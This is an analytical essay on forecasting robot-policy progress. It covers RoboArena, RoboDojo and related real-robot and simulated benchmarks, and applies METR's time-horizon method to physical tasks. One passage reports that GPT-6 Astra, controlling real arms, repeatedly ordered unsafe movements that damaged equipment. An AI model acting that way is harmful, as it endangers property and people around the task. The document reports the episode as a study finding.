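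The progress scores are absolute, and their averages rise almost in a straight line, from 35% for π0 to 48% for π0.5 and 61% for DreamZero. They are hard to interpret as a trend because they come from different sessions, and evaluators are free to change the tasks they set. Atreya and colleagues count it as an advantage that tasks can become harder as policies improve, but this can hide improvement over time. If ability and difficulty both rise from 0 to 1, the success rate stays at 50% and the scores don't show the improvement.

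It isn't clear that this has happened yet. Badithela and colleagues looked for gradual changes in the results of 34 policies, including RoboArena's, and found no significant ones. I would not rely much on that finding.

The check could easily miss a small shift. If progress scores have a standard deviation of 40 points (an assumed figure), comparing π0's first 500 trials with its last 500 would reliably detect only a change of about 7 points or more. That is larger than the 2-point gap between π0.5 and π0-FAST.

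The range of tasks is also narrow. RoboArena tests one kind of arm, and Paxton describes its tasks as largely pick and place. Evaluators have also tried wiping, folding and pouring, and the original seven policies did badly at tasks with tools or cloth. A policy that improved only at tool and cloth tasks would gain little in the ratings as long as few evaluators test them.

With few evaluators, one laboratory's habits can also affect how policies rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting their sites into two halves and ranking the policies separately in each. On the DROID arm, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the SO-101, a cheap small arm, they agreed on only 59%. The combined ranking also needed many comparisons to stabilize. Rankings from random subsets of 4,755 comparisons, 83% of the data, still ordered an average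 of one pair in twenty differently from the ranking based on all the data.

### Keeping old policies in the pool

Regularly retesting a few old policies would fix much of this problem. RoboArena is well placed to do so because its robot setup is standard and policies run on servers, so evaluators don't need to install them. It has also had π0 in its pool from the start.

If evaluators kept comparing each new policy directly with π0, forecasters would have a measure of the gap between the two that doesn't depend on which other policies are in the pool. π0's progress scores would also show whether the test had changed. If its average fell from 35% to 25% while the policy stayed the same, the tasks must have become harder, the judges must have become stricter, or the robots must have become more worn. With the same assumed standard deviation, 64 trials in a season would be enough to estimate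 π0's average with a standard error of 5 points.

RoboColosseum's evaluators rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10, which can partly substitute for using an unchanged policy as a reference. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. A forecaster could compare old and new policies at the same rated difficulty, but people may well start to call a task easy once robots can do it, a problem that an unchanged policy avoids.

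However, the server running an old policy has to stay unchanged. A developer who hosts a policy can update it or switch it off, so the maintainers would do better to host old policies themselves, though this is possible only if the weights are public. Old policies also stop being useful for comparison once they nearly always lose. If a new policy beats π0 in 57 of 60 comparisons, the estimated gap is 2.9 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.6, and a few lucky trials would change it a lot. The maintainers would have to add a stronger reference policy before then and test it against π0 while π0 still wins reasonably often.

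## RoboDojo and testing on standard robots over the internet

RoboArena's evaluators share a robot setup but choose everything else themselves. Researchers at universities in China, Hong Kong and the United States released RoboDojo in July 2026. It fixes the tasks, table, lights, cameras and position of every object, and developers connect their policies to its robots over the internet. RoboDojo also includes a simulation that uses the same software interface, so forecasters can compare the simulated and real results of ten policies that one team tested.

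### Forty-two simulated tasks and eighteen real ones

The simulated part has 42 tasks for a pair of ARX X5 arms. Each policy gets 50 trials per task, or 2,100 in all. *RoboDojo* sorts the tasks into five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | stack three bowls, with half the trials in altered scenes |
| Precision | 8 | insert tubes into narrow holes |
| Long-Horizon | 8 | sort several objects into their places |
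| Memory | 6 | pick the object that matches one seen earlier on a conveyor belt |
| Open | 8 | pick up whichever object the instruction names |

The overall success rate is the average of the five group averages, so one memory task counts as much as two generalization tasks. Developers can fine-tune their policies on 100 demonstrations of each task in the first four groups. The Open tasks have no demonstrations because they are meant to test whether a policy can apply its skills to new goals.

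The real-robot part has 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots: the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X. The tasks include making bread, inserting a charger, stacking bowls and hanging up mugs. Each policy gets ten trials per task, again after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations of that task.

Each robot stands at a white table inside a curtained frame with its own LED lights, and rigid mounts hold the arms and the head camera in place. Evaluators reset each scene by matching it to an overlaid picture, as Toyota's operators did. The policy can run on the developer's own server, as in RoboArena. The time limit for each task is 1.5 times the length of a fairly slow demonstration. Three people then score a video of the trial without knowing which policy they are watching, and the average of their scores is the trial's score.

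Teams can practise on the public layouts, so the organisers also run each official entry on hidden ones and reject it if the two success rates differ significantly. This check needs many trials when success is rare. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 trials on each set of layouts, by the formula used for Toyota's trials, far more than the 180 in the real test. The check also can't detect whether a team has spent months training for these particular tasks.

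The publication rule is more useful for measuring trends. A team must release its policy's weights and code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. Anyone could then rerun a 2026 policy beside a 2028 one, as long as the simulator or the robots still work. Closed policies appear on a separate, unverified list.

### Evaluation time and repeatability

The 180 real trials averaged 67 seconds each for π0.5, including resets. Ten trials of a task took from 5.7 minutes for taking LEGO apart to 24 minutes for making food. In a separate test, people needed an average of 14 seconds to reset a scene with five objects. These times exclude scoring. If three people watch every trial at normal speed, scoring adds roughly eight hours of work per policy, more than twice the length of the test.

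The policy's server was on the same local network as the robot. A team on another continent would have a slower connection, which could hurt its policy on tasks that need quick corrections.

In simulation, eight consumer graphics cards ran 1.64 million steps with π0.5 in 7 hours and 7 minutes. The same work took 11 hours and 38 minutes when all the scenes running in parallel had to be the same.

When the organisers repeated the real tests in three rounds, the overall success rates barely changed, but results on single tasks varied a lot. π0.5's success rate at storing an object in a safe had a standard deviation of 23.1 percentage points across the rounds. With ten trials per task, chance alone produces a spread of about 10 to 20 points.

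The overall scores varied less between rounds than chance would predict. For π0.5, 180 independent trials would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, but the standard deviation across the three rounds was 1.0. The more likely reason is that every round used the same layouts, and a policy that fails on a layout once tends to fail on it again, though the rounds could also have agreed by luck. New layouts or retrained policies would probably change the scores more. The rounds didn't test retraining, because the organisers trained each policy only once per robot body for the real tests.

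### The July results

On 3 July 2026, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest overall success rate of 30 policies in simulation, at 8.80%. Three expert teleoperators using virtual-reality headsets achieved 76.03% under the same time limits. The policies did worst on the Open tasks, where the best policy succeeded in 1.67% of trials and the teleoperators in 79.75%. The policies' low scores leave plenty of room for improvement, while scores on LIBERO no longer do.

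Many failures occurred because policies didn't check whether a step had worked. In a task that involved inserting a key, policies that had failed to grip or align the key often tried to insert it anyway.

On the real robots, human teleoperators completed every trial. π0.5, the best of ten policies, completed 12.8% of trials on average, with 13.3% on the ARX X5, 21.7% on the Piper and 3.3% on the Piper X. None of the other nine policies completed any trials on the Piper X. Each robot has its own six tasks, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the Piper X is harder to control or was given harder tasks.

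One task also had a large effect on the real-robot leaderboard. The ten policies succeeded in 67 of their 1,800 trials, and 33 of those successes came from stacking bowls on the Piper. If the organisers had chosen a harder task instead, the total could have fallen by about half.

### Altered scenes

The 12 generalization tasks show how far the simulated scores depend on familiar surroundings. In half of the trials, the simulator changes the background, the light and the objects, and can add up to 25 pieces of clutter. The table gives average progress scores out of 100:

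| Policy | Standard scenes | Altered scenes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67% |
| π0.5 | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 13.81 | 1.05 | 92% |

The first three policies are nearly level in standard scenes. In altered scenes, Spatial Forcing scores more than four times as high as Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which drops to seventh place. Spatial Forcing is a version of π0.5 with extra training in 3D spatial structure, which may explain why it holds up slightly better than π0.5. All the policies had some preparation for such changes, because the training data included 100 demonstrations of simple pick-and-place movements in varied scenes.

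### Do the simulated and real rankings agree?

Ten policies appear on both leaderboards. Spearman's rank correlation compares their order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks.

| Policy | Simulated score | Rank | Real score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.41 | 1 | 22.9 | 1 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 10.13 | 2 | 7.6 | 5 | 9 |
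| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.93 | 3 | 7.9 | 4 | 1 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.40 | 4 | 4.1 | 8 | 16 |
| GalaxeaVLA G0 | 5.82 | 5 | 9.0 | 3 | 4 |
| π0 | 3.48 | 6 | 5.8 | 7 | 1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.85 | 7 | 5.9 | 6 | 1 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.48 | 8 | 12.0 | 2 | 36 |
| DM0 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.0 | 10 | 1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.23 | 10 | 1.6 | 9 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 70, so ρ = 1 − 420/990 = 0.58. With only ten policies, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so there may be no relation.

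InternVLA-A1 causes about half of the disagreement. It ranked 17th of all 30 policies in simulation and second of ten on the real robots. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.77. But 11 of its 13 real successes came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles, so its high rank is weak evidence of its ability on the other 16 tasks. A forecaster with only simulated scores can't know which policy will be the exception, so dropping it after seeing the results would be hard to justify.

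The correlation falls to 0.50 when only the real results from the ARX X5 are counted, even though that is the only robot the simulator uses. The MMRV, a measure of ranking errors that SIMPLER proposed, is 0.045. This looks slightly better than SIMPLER's 0.056, mostly because nine of the ten real scores lie between 0 and 12, where even a badly wrong order produces only small errors.

The organisers deliberately did not match the simulated tasks to the real ones, so the correlation of 0.58 measures how well the simulated leaderboard predicts performance on other tasks with real arms. This is more useful to a forecaster than a measure of the simulator's accuracy, which is what the figures for SIMPLER and PolaRiS provide. Even an accurate simulator could give a different ranking if its tasks needed different skills. For these ten policies, the simulated leaderboard identified the best and the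 two worst but was a poor guide to the rest.

### GPT-6 Astra controls the arms

In September 2026, a team including several of RoboDojo's organisers tested whether general language models could control the simulated arms directly (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no robot training or demonstrations. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of both grippers, and replied with a new target position for one or both of them. Ordinary planning software worked out the joint movements. The model then received new images and a note of how far the grippers had ended up from their targets. It had up to 100 turns per trial. Only movement counted towards the simulator's step limit, so the model could think for longer without using up steps.

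GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials, more than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard of 10 September. The best of those, DM0.5, had 19.34%. With 2,100 trials, the standard error on GPT-6 Astra's score is about 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. The results by group differ sharply:

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best specialised policy in the group |
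|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% (Xiaomi-Robotics-1) |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% (GalaxeaVLA G0.5) |
| Long-Horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% (GalaxeaVLA G0.5) |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% (DM0.5) |
| Open | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% (MolmoAct2) |

The model did best where understanding the instruction was the hard part. It arranged number tiles into the largest possible number in 60% of trials and solved an equation with tiles in 40%, while no specialised policy exceeded 5% on either task. It did badly at contact and fine positioning. It never inserted the tubes, while DM0.5 did so in 59.3% of trials. It built the tower in 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for G0.5, and in one trial it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task it could pick out the right tile but completed none of the 50 trials.

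Its first place depends on how the groups are weighted. Without the Open tasks, DM0.5 leads by 23.7% to 20.4%. Excluding those tasks is defensible because the specialised policies had no demonstrations of them, but so is including them, because a generalist policy ought to manage without demonstrations.

The two kinds of policy also had different information. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a description of each task and of how the simulator awards partial credit. The specialised policies got only the instruction, though they had trained on 100 demonstrations of most tasks. It isn't obvious which kind had the advantage.

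Demonstrations did not help GPT-6 Astra. On 340 matched trials, its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with one given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one given in words. It was better at correcting itself. On eight pick-up scenes that it had already solved, it still succeeded in all eight when the camera images were upside down. It succeeded in three of the eight when software shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres in a random direction.

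The result doesn't extend to language models in general. With the same tools, the earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of trials, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of a smaller set. The two OpenAI models are unusually easy to compare over time because they come from one developer and used the same interface on the same test, but two data points are too few to establish a trend.

The test on real robots had to stop early because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Zhang and colleagues kept 33 trials on 12 tasks, and the only complete success was in stacking bowls. These trials are a selection from an unfinished test, so 1 in 33 is not a fair estimate of the model's success rate. They still show how misleading its rank in simulation could be. OpenWAM-α, which scored only 11.92% in simulation, completed 24.4% of the official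 real-robot test.

### From 8.80% to 19.34% in ten weeks

Between 3 July and 10 September, the best specialised score in simulation more than doubled. These two scores alone give a doubling time of 61 days, and at that rate the score would pass 100% in early February 2027. (Robocurve's 54-day doubling time for robot control comes from a fit to six RoboDojo tasks.) A forecaster needs to know why the score rose before extending the trend.

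The test seems to have stayed the same, since Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 8.80% on both dates and Spatial Forcing and π0.5 also kept their scores. But ten new policies had joined the leaderboard, and five of them took the top five places among specialised policies.

Four of the new entries have direct predecessors, which makes it possible to compare successive policies from the same developer:

| Earlier policy | Success rate | Successor | Success rate |
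|---|---|---|---|
| DM0 | 0.05% | DM0.5 | 19.34% |
| GalaxeaVLA G0 | 2.96% | GalaxeaVLA G0.5 | 14.88% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.18% | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.93% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.08% | InternVLA-A1.5 | 7.14% |

All four successors are much better at these tasks, which is the best evidence that the rise reflects real progress. The real-robot leaderboard also supports this. OpenWAM-α's 24.4% is nearly twice π0.5's 12.8% in July, too large a difference to be chance. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar turnover across several benchmarks. Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies in its November index had come out within the previous three months, so they were not old models added late.

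The ten weeks are still the wrong period for measuring the improvement. The July paper already mentions G0.5 as an existing policy, although it was not yet on the leaderboard. Part of the summer's apparent progress therefore happened before the summer began. GalaxeaVLA G0 dates from 2025 and DM0 from February 2026, so the gains in the table took at least several months.

Training effort may account for another part. RoboDojo's organisers trained the first 30 policies themselves and used one method to integrate them all. Later entries probably came mostly from developers who knew their own policy well and wanted a high rank. MolmoAct2's success rate rose from 0.38% in July to 5.03% in September under the same name, perhaps because someone trained it again with better settings. DM0's 0.05% may also reflect poor preparation, since it moved so erratically on the real robots that the operators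 had to watch it closely or step in. If so, the jump to DM0.5 exaggerates how much its developer improved the policy.

The average also doesn't show where the gains came from. DM0.5 leads Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA by 10.5 points, and about two thirds of that lead comes from the six memory tasks, mainly from three of them. On the other four groups, the best average rose from 9.0% for Spatial Forcing to 16.8% for G0.5. That is still a large gain, but it came from a different policy than DM0.5, one the July paper had already named.

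Both explanations are partly right. The new policies are better, and their improvement appeared on the leaderboard in a burst because it had only just opened. A forecaster could separate the two effects by plotting each score against the policy's release date and having one team train old and new policies with the same effort. Such training is possible for specialised policies, because verified entries must publish their weights, but not for GPT-6 Astra.

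The lead has since changed again. Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company Simate had taken first place with the help of an automated research system. Such a system can try many training variants against a benchmark, so a model's score may rise faster than its ability at other tasks. In October, 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reported progress scores of 46.58 for WorldScape R²SI and 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo-Agent, a separate leaderboard. Plotting 46.58 after DM0.5's success rate of 19.34% would mix two measures as well as two leaderboards.

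More developers can now train for RoboDojo's tasks. *RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has added them to Isaac Lab-Arena, its toolkit for testing policies in simulation. This helps teams catch faults before they use a real robot, but also makes it easier to tune a policy to RoboDojo.

### RoboChallenge and RoboColosseum

RoboChallenge began offering tests on real robots over the internet in October 2025, nine months before RoboDojo. Yakefu and colleagues at the robotics company Dexmal and at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, built it around 30 fixed tasks. Its first paper covered half as many policies as RoboDojo's real-robot leaderboard in July, but on more tasks.

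The two also differ in who runs them. A non-profit foundation maintains RoboDojo's leaderboard and keeps companies out of the official tests. Dexmal competes on that leaderboard, and the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reported on 31 August that Dexmal had taken first place. Dexmal therefore has a stake in how people measure robot policies, and it both sets the RoboChallenge test and enters it. Nothing suggests that it has favoured its own entries, but outside scorers would make RoboChallenge's results easier to trust.

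Tests over the internet can also be very small. On armnet, anyone can submit the name of a publicly available robot policy and watch 20 trials on a pair of cheap SO-101 arms. The robot has to press a green button with one arm and a yellow button with the other. The buttons spring back, so nobody has to reset the scene, and electronics in the box record each success. This removes nearly all of the human work, but few household tasks reset themselves in this way.

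RoboColosseum, the network with paid operators, plans to expand to a wide variety of robots and settings. It will offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments, according to a Hugging Face announcement summarised in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026). The robots range from SO-101 and Franka arms to Unitree's G1 humanoids. Testing this way would cover many more real-world conditions than RoboDojo's curtained tables, but the results would be harder to repeat exactly.

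At three minutes per trial, 10,000 hours would allow 200,000 trials. The five-policy trend line from the discussion of Toyota's trials needed 38,500 trials, so this would be enough for about five such trend lines. If the organisers instead spread the trials evenly over 100 robots and 50 policies, each policy would get only 40 trials on each robot, too few to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one on any single robot.

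O'Shei adds that the project will publish a recording of every trial, including the failures. This would let future judges score old and new trials by the same standard.

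## METR's time horizons and the attempt to include physical tasks

DM0.5's RoboDojo score and ΔWAM's LIBERO score can't usefully be plotted together, because they are success rates on different sets of tasks. For software, METR avoids this problem by converting scores into human working time. A time horizon of one hour means that a system succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. If the same conversion worked for robots, laboratories could test different tasks and still plot their results on one trend line.

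### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The estimate has three steps:

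1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 10 and 40 minutes give 20 minutes. For tasks without usable times, researchers estimate one.
2. An AI system attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A computer fits a curve for the system's probability of success, p, at a task with human time t:

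ln[p/(1−p)] = β × log₂(h/t)

The fit gives the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose a system succeeds in 77% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 23% of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. The log-odds are 1.2 and −1.2, a fall of 2.4 over four doublings of task length, so β is 0.6. The log-odds reach zero after two doublings, so the 50% time horizon is one hour. On the same curve, the system reaches 80% success only at tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of that length. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

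They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. For systems released since 2023, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on a larger suite, so the choice of tasks also has some effect on the trend.

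Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

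The longest tasks limit what the method can measure, because a system that completes nearly every task fails too rarely to show where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that would take people far longer, but those human times are at least partly estimates.

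Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. If every human time in the suite were twice as long, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various errors added to the human times. None of them changed the doubling time by more than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

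Such errors still affect forecast dates. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, switching from one group's times to the other's would shift the forecast date for a one-week horizon by 16 to 29 months.

### Nine benchmarks and a car

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to other kinds of work. METR took scores that others had published on nine benchmarks, running almost no new trials itself, and found or estimated how long the tasks take people. For many benchmarks, only one overall percentage is published, which isn't enough to find both h and β. In those cases METR assumed β was 0.6, the average for the software tasks, and searched for the value of h that would produce the published score.

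Horizons in programming, mathematics contests and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Agents that operated a computer through its screen or used web pages had far shorter horizons, but these grew at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The computer-use results are the closest to robotics. OSWorld, one of those benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined. The agent often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place, much as a robot may identify the right cup but close its gripper beside it. Poor aim probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the page as text.

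METR left out video because a video's length predicted the difficulty of its questions too weakly. It excluded a benchmark if β, which measures how strongly length predicts difficulty, was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slight decline continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long.

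The only physical series in the findings is for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. If that trend continued for five years, the horizon would grow eightfold, while a software horizon that kept doubling every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

### Converting miles into a horizon

A disengagement happens when the driver takes over from the system or the system gives up control. METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements for each software version, weighted city and highway miles equally, and converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway.

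If disengagements occur at a constant average rate, with a mean time m between them, the probability of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m). Setting this to one half gives

h = m × ln 2 ≈ 0.69m

A hypothetical version that travels 40 miles between disengagements, 20 in the city and 20 on the highway, has a mean time of 60 minutes and a 50% horizon of 42 minutes. The factor ln 2 is the same for every version, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The horizon for 99% success, which is more relevant for a car without a driver, is 69 times shorter than the one for 50%, or about 36 seconds in this example.

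The disengagement rate isn't constant on real roads. Suppose a version disengages every 20 minutes on hard streets and every 200 minutes on easy ones, and drivers spend half their time on each. The overall mean is 36 minutes, and the formula gives a horizon of 25 minutes. But if each trip stays on one kind of street, half the trips would last 36 minutes without a disengagement.

The data come from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two third-party apps. Volunteers choose where to switch the system on, and METR acknowledges that they may use it only where they know it works. In the example, if drivers learned to spend only 20% of their time on the hard streets, the mean would rise from 36 to 71 minutes with no change to the software. That is almost a doubling, equal to nearly 20 months of progress on METR's trend. The bias can also go the other way, since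 drivers who trust a new version may try it on harder roads. METR weights city and highway miles equally, but this corrects only for shifts between those two types of driving.

Drivers also decide when to take over. A nervous driver who brakes early at junctions lowers the score, while one who has grown used to the system may wait longer. Nobody can measure these effects by rerunning an old version of the software on today's roads with the same drivers.

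A bigger problem, according to METR, is that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data the method needs. The trend therefore covers only Tesla's product, and the best driving systems may have improved faster or slower. It is also weak evidence about robot arms, because they have to touch things in the right way, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them.

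### What happened to RLBench

The appendix of METR's study has an entry for RLBench, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and stacking blocks. METR took scores from the public leaderboard and used the length of the demonstrations for 18 tasks as the human completion times. But the written findings give no horizon or doubling time for RLBench. METR lists task-level results for RLBench and three other benchmarks first among its possible future experiments, because they would show whether longer tasks are harder on these benchmarks.

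The demonstrations are an odd source of human times because no person does the tasks. RLBench's designers generate them with a motion planner, a program that calculates a path through a series of set points, so a demonstration's length depends on how far and how fast the simulated arm moves.

Without task-level results, METR would also have to assume a value for β, and the horizon depends heavily on it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of trials on tasks that all take 10 seconds:

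| Assumed β | Horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22 seconds | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 50 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 minutes | 5.5 |

If the best policy's success rate rose from 50% to 80% in a year, the doubling time would be about ten, five or two months depending on the assumption used, so the assumption would mostly determine the trend.

A later METR note, from January 2026, puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about 2 minutes. This shows how much horizons can differ between domains, but a figure for one chore does not measure manipulation in general. Robocurve has since used METR's approach to estimate a 54-day doubling time for robot control.

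### Is a longer task harder for a robot?

The method works only if human time predicts difficulty for the system being tested. Two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this for METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, shared by all the systems:

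ln[p/(1−p)] = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability, and the shape of f shows how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

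Nguyen and Fithian ask whether the measure chosen for any such scale predicts success, and whether equal steps along it mean the same everywhere. They name robotics as a promising field for the approach but warn that the time a task takes a human may not be the best measure there. They have no robot data, so this is only a suggestion, but the robot tests described earlier support it.

A person can insert a key in a few seconds, but RoboDojo's policies often failed at it. People are quick because they feel the key touch the lock and turn it slightly until it slides in. The time a person takes therefore doesn't measure how hard the task is for a robot with a stiff gripper and a camera. On ManipulationNet's peg board, a person might need a few more seconds for the 0.02-millimetre gap than for the 3-millimetre one, while a robot arm accurate to a tenth of a millimetre may go from nearly always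 succeeding to nearly always failing.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of trials at a key task that takes a person 3 seconds, and in 80% of trials at wiping a table, which takes a person 40 seconds. With β at 0.6, the first result alone gives a horizon of 0.1 seconds, and the second alone gives 3.3 minutes. A suite containing both kinds of task would give a horizon in between, depending on how many of each its designers included.

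In RoboDojo's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra did well at arranging number tiles but never managed to insert the tubes, while the reverse was true of DM0.5. Whichever task takes people longer, one system does better on it and the other does worse, so human time can't rank the two tasks by difficulty for both systems. No other single measure could either, because a different task is harder for each system. Forecasters could still fit separate trends for language models and specialised policies, or for tasks that depend on reasoning and tasks that depend on physical contact.

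The time a task takes humans is a better measure of its difficulty for robots when tasks consist of similar steps. If a robot has a 90% chance of completing each step, it completes five steps 59% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time, so longer chores are harder. But real chores seldom have such uniform steps, and RoboLab's difficulty labels, which depend partly on the number of steps, predicted π0.5's results poorly.

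### Hours of the same movement

A robot that puts a bottle in a crate every ten seconds makes 2,880 placements in an eight-hour shift. If the shift counts as one task, the robot must make them all without a failure to succeed. It reaches a 50% horizon of eight hours when it fails about once in 4,150 placements. A robot that fails once in 100 placements has a horizon of under 12 minutes, although it can do the same placement.

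METR doesn't count repeated short tasks as one long task. By its rule, solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. Likewise, the work with the bottles is a ten-second task done 2,880 times, and both robots would succeed at it far more than 50% of the time. Without this rule, an ordinary factory arm that repeats one programmed movement for weeks could have a longer horizon than any generalist policy. But the rule also discards the difference between one failure in 100 and one in 4,150, which determines whether a factory can leave the robot unattended.

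The Tesla series fits this rule badly. Some drives need planning from start to finish, but an hour on a highway is largely the same few seconds of steering repeated, and METR counts it as an hour-long task. METR's driving horizon mainly measures reliability. Software horizons depend partly on reliability too, since a long project has more steps that can go wrong, but they also reflect work in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. A slower trend for Tesla therefore doesn't show that physical abilities in general improve more slowly than software abilities.

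For repeated work, the mean time between failures or human interventions is a better measure, and it doesn't require data on how long people take to do the work. It has no ceiling, so forecasters can fit a doubling time to it directly, as long as the work and the rules for intervening stay the same.

### A horizon suited to robots

Adapting METR's method to robots could link tests that have no tasks in common, such as LIBERO and a harder successor. If forecasters knew how long people take to do the tasks in both, they could extend one trend from the old test to the new one, as METR does when it adds longer tasks.

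Timing people as they teleoperate the robot gives a more suitable measure of task length than timing them with their bare hands. A person who controls the same arm through the same cameras has the same stiff gripper and lack of touch, so the key should take much longer than 3 seconds and the table perhaps only a little longer than 40. Developers already have many such times because they record teleoperated demonstrations to train their policies. The recorded movements in DROID average about 17 seconds.

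Teleoperators sometimes fail as well. To account for human failures in its study of other domains, METR divided the human time by the human success rate on some benchmarks, which gives the expected time until somebody succeeds. RoboDojo's experts succeeded in 76% of simulated trials, so a task that took them 30 seconds would count as about 39 seconds. The control equipment would have to stay the same, because a better headset would shorten the human times and make every robot's measured horizon shorter.

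Existing robot tests cover too small a range of task lengths to show whether human completion time predicts difficulty for robots. METR's software tasks run from about a second to 30 hours. On RoboDojo's physical tasks, π0.5 needed between 34 seconds and 2.4 minutes per trial, including resets, which is only about two doublings. Even if human time predicted difficulty as well as it does in software, the odds of success would change by a factor of only about 3.5 over that range, and differences in grip and precision could easily hide the effect.

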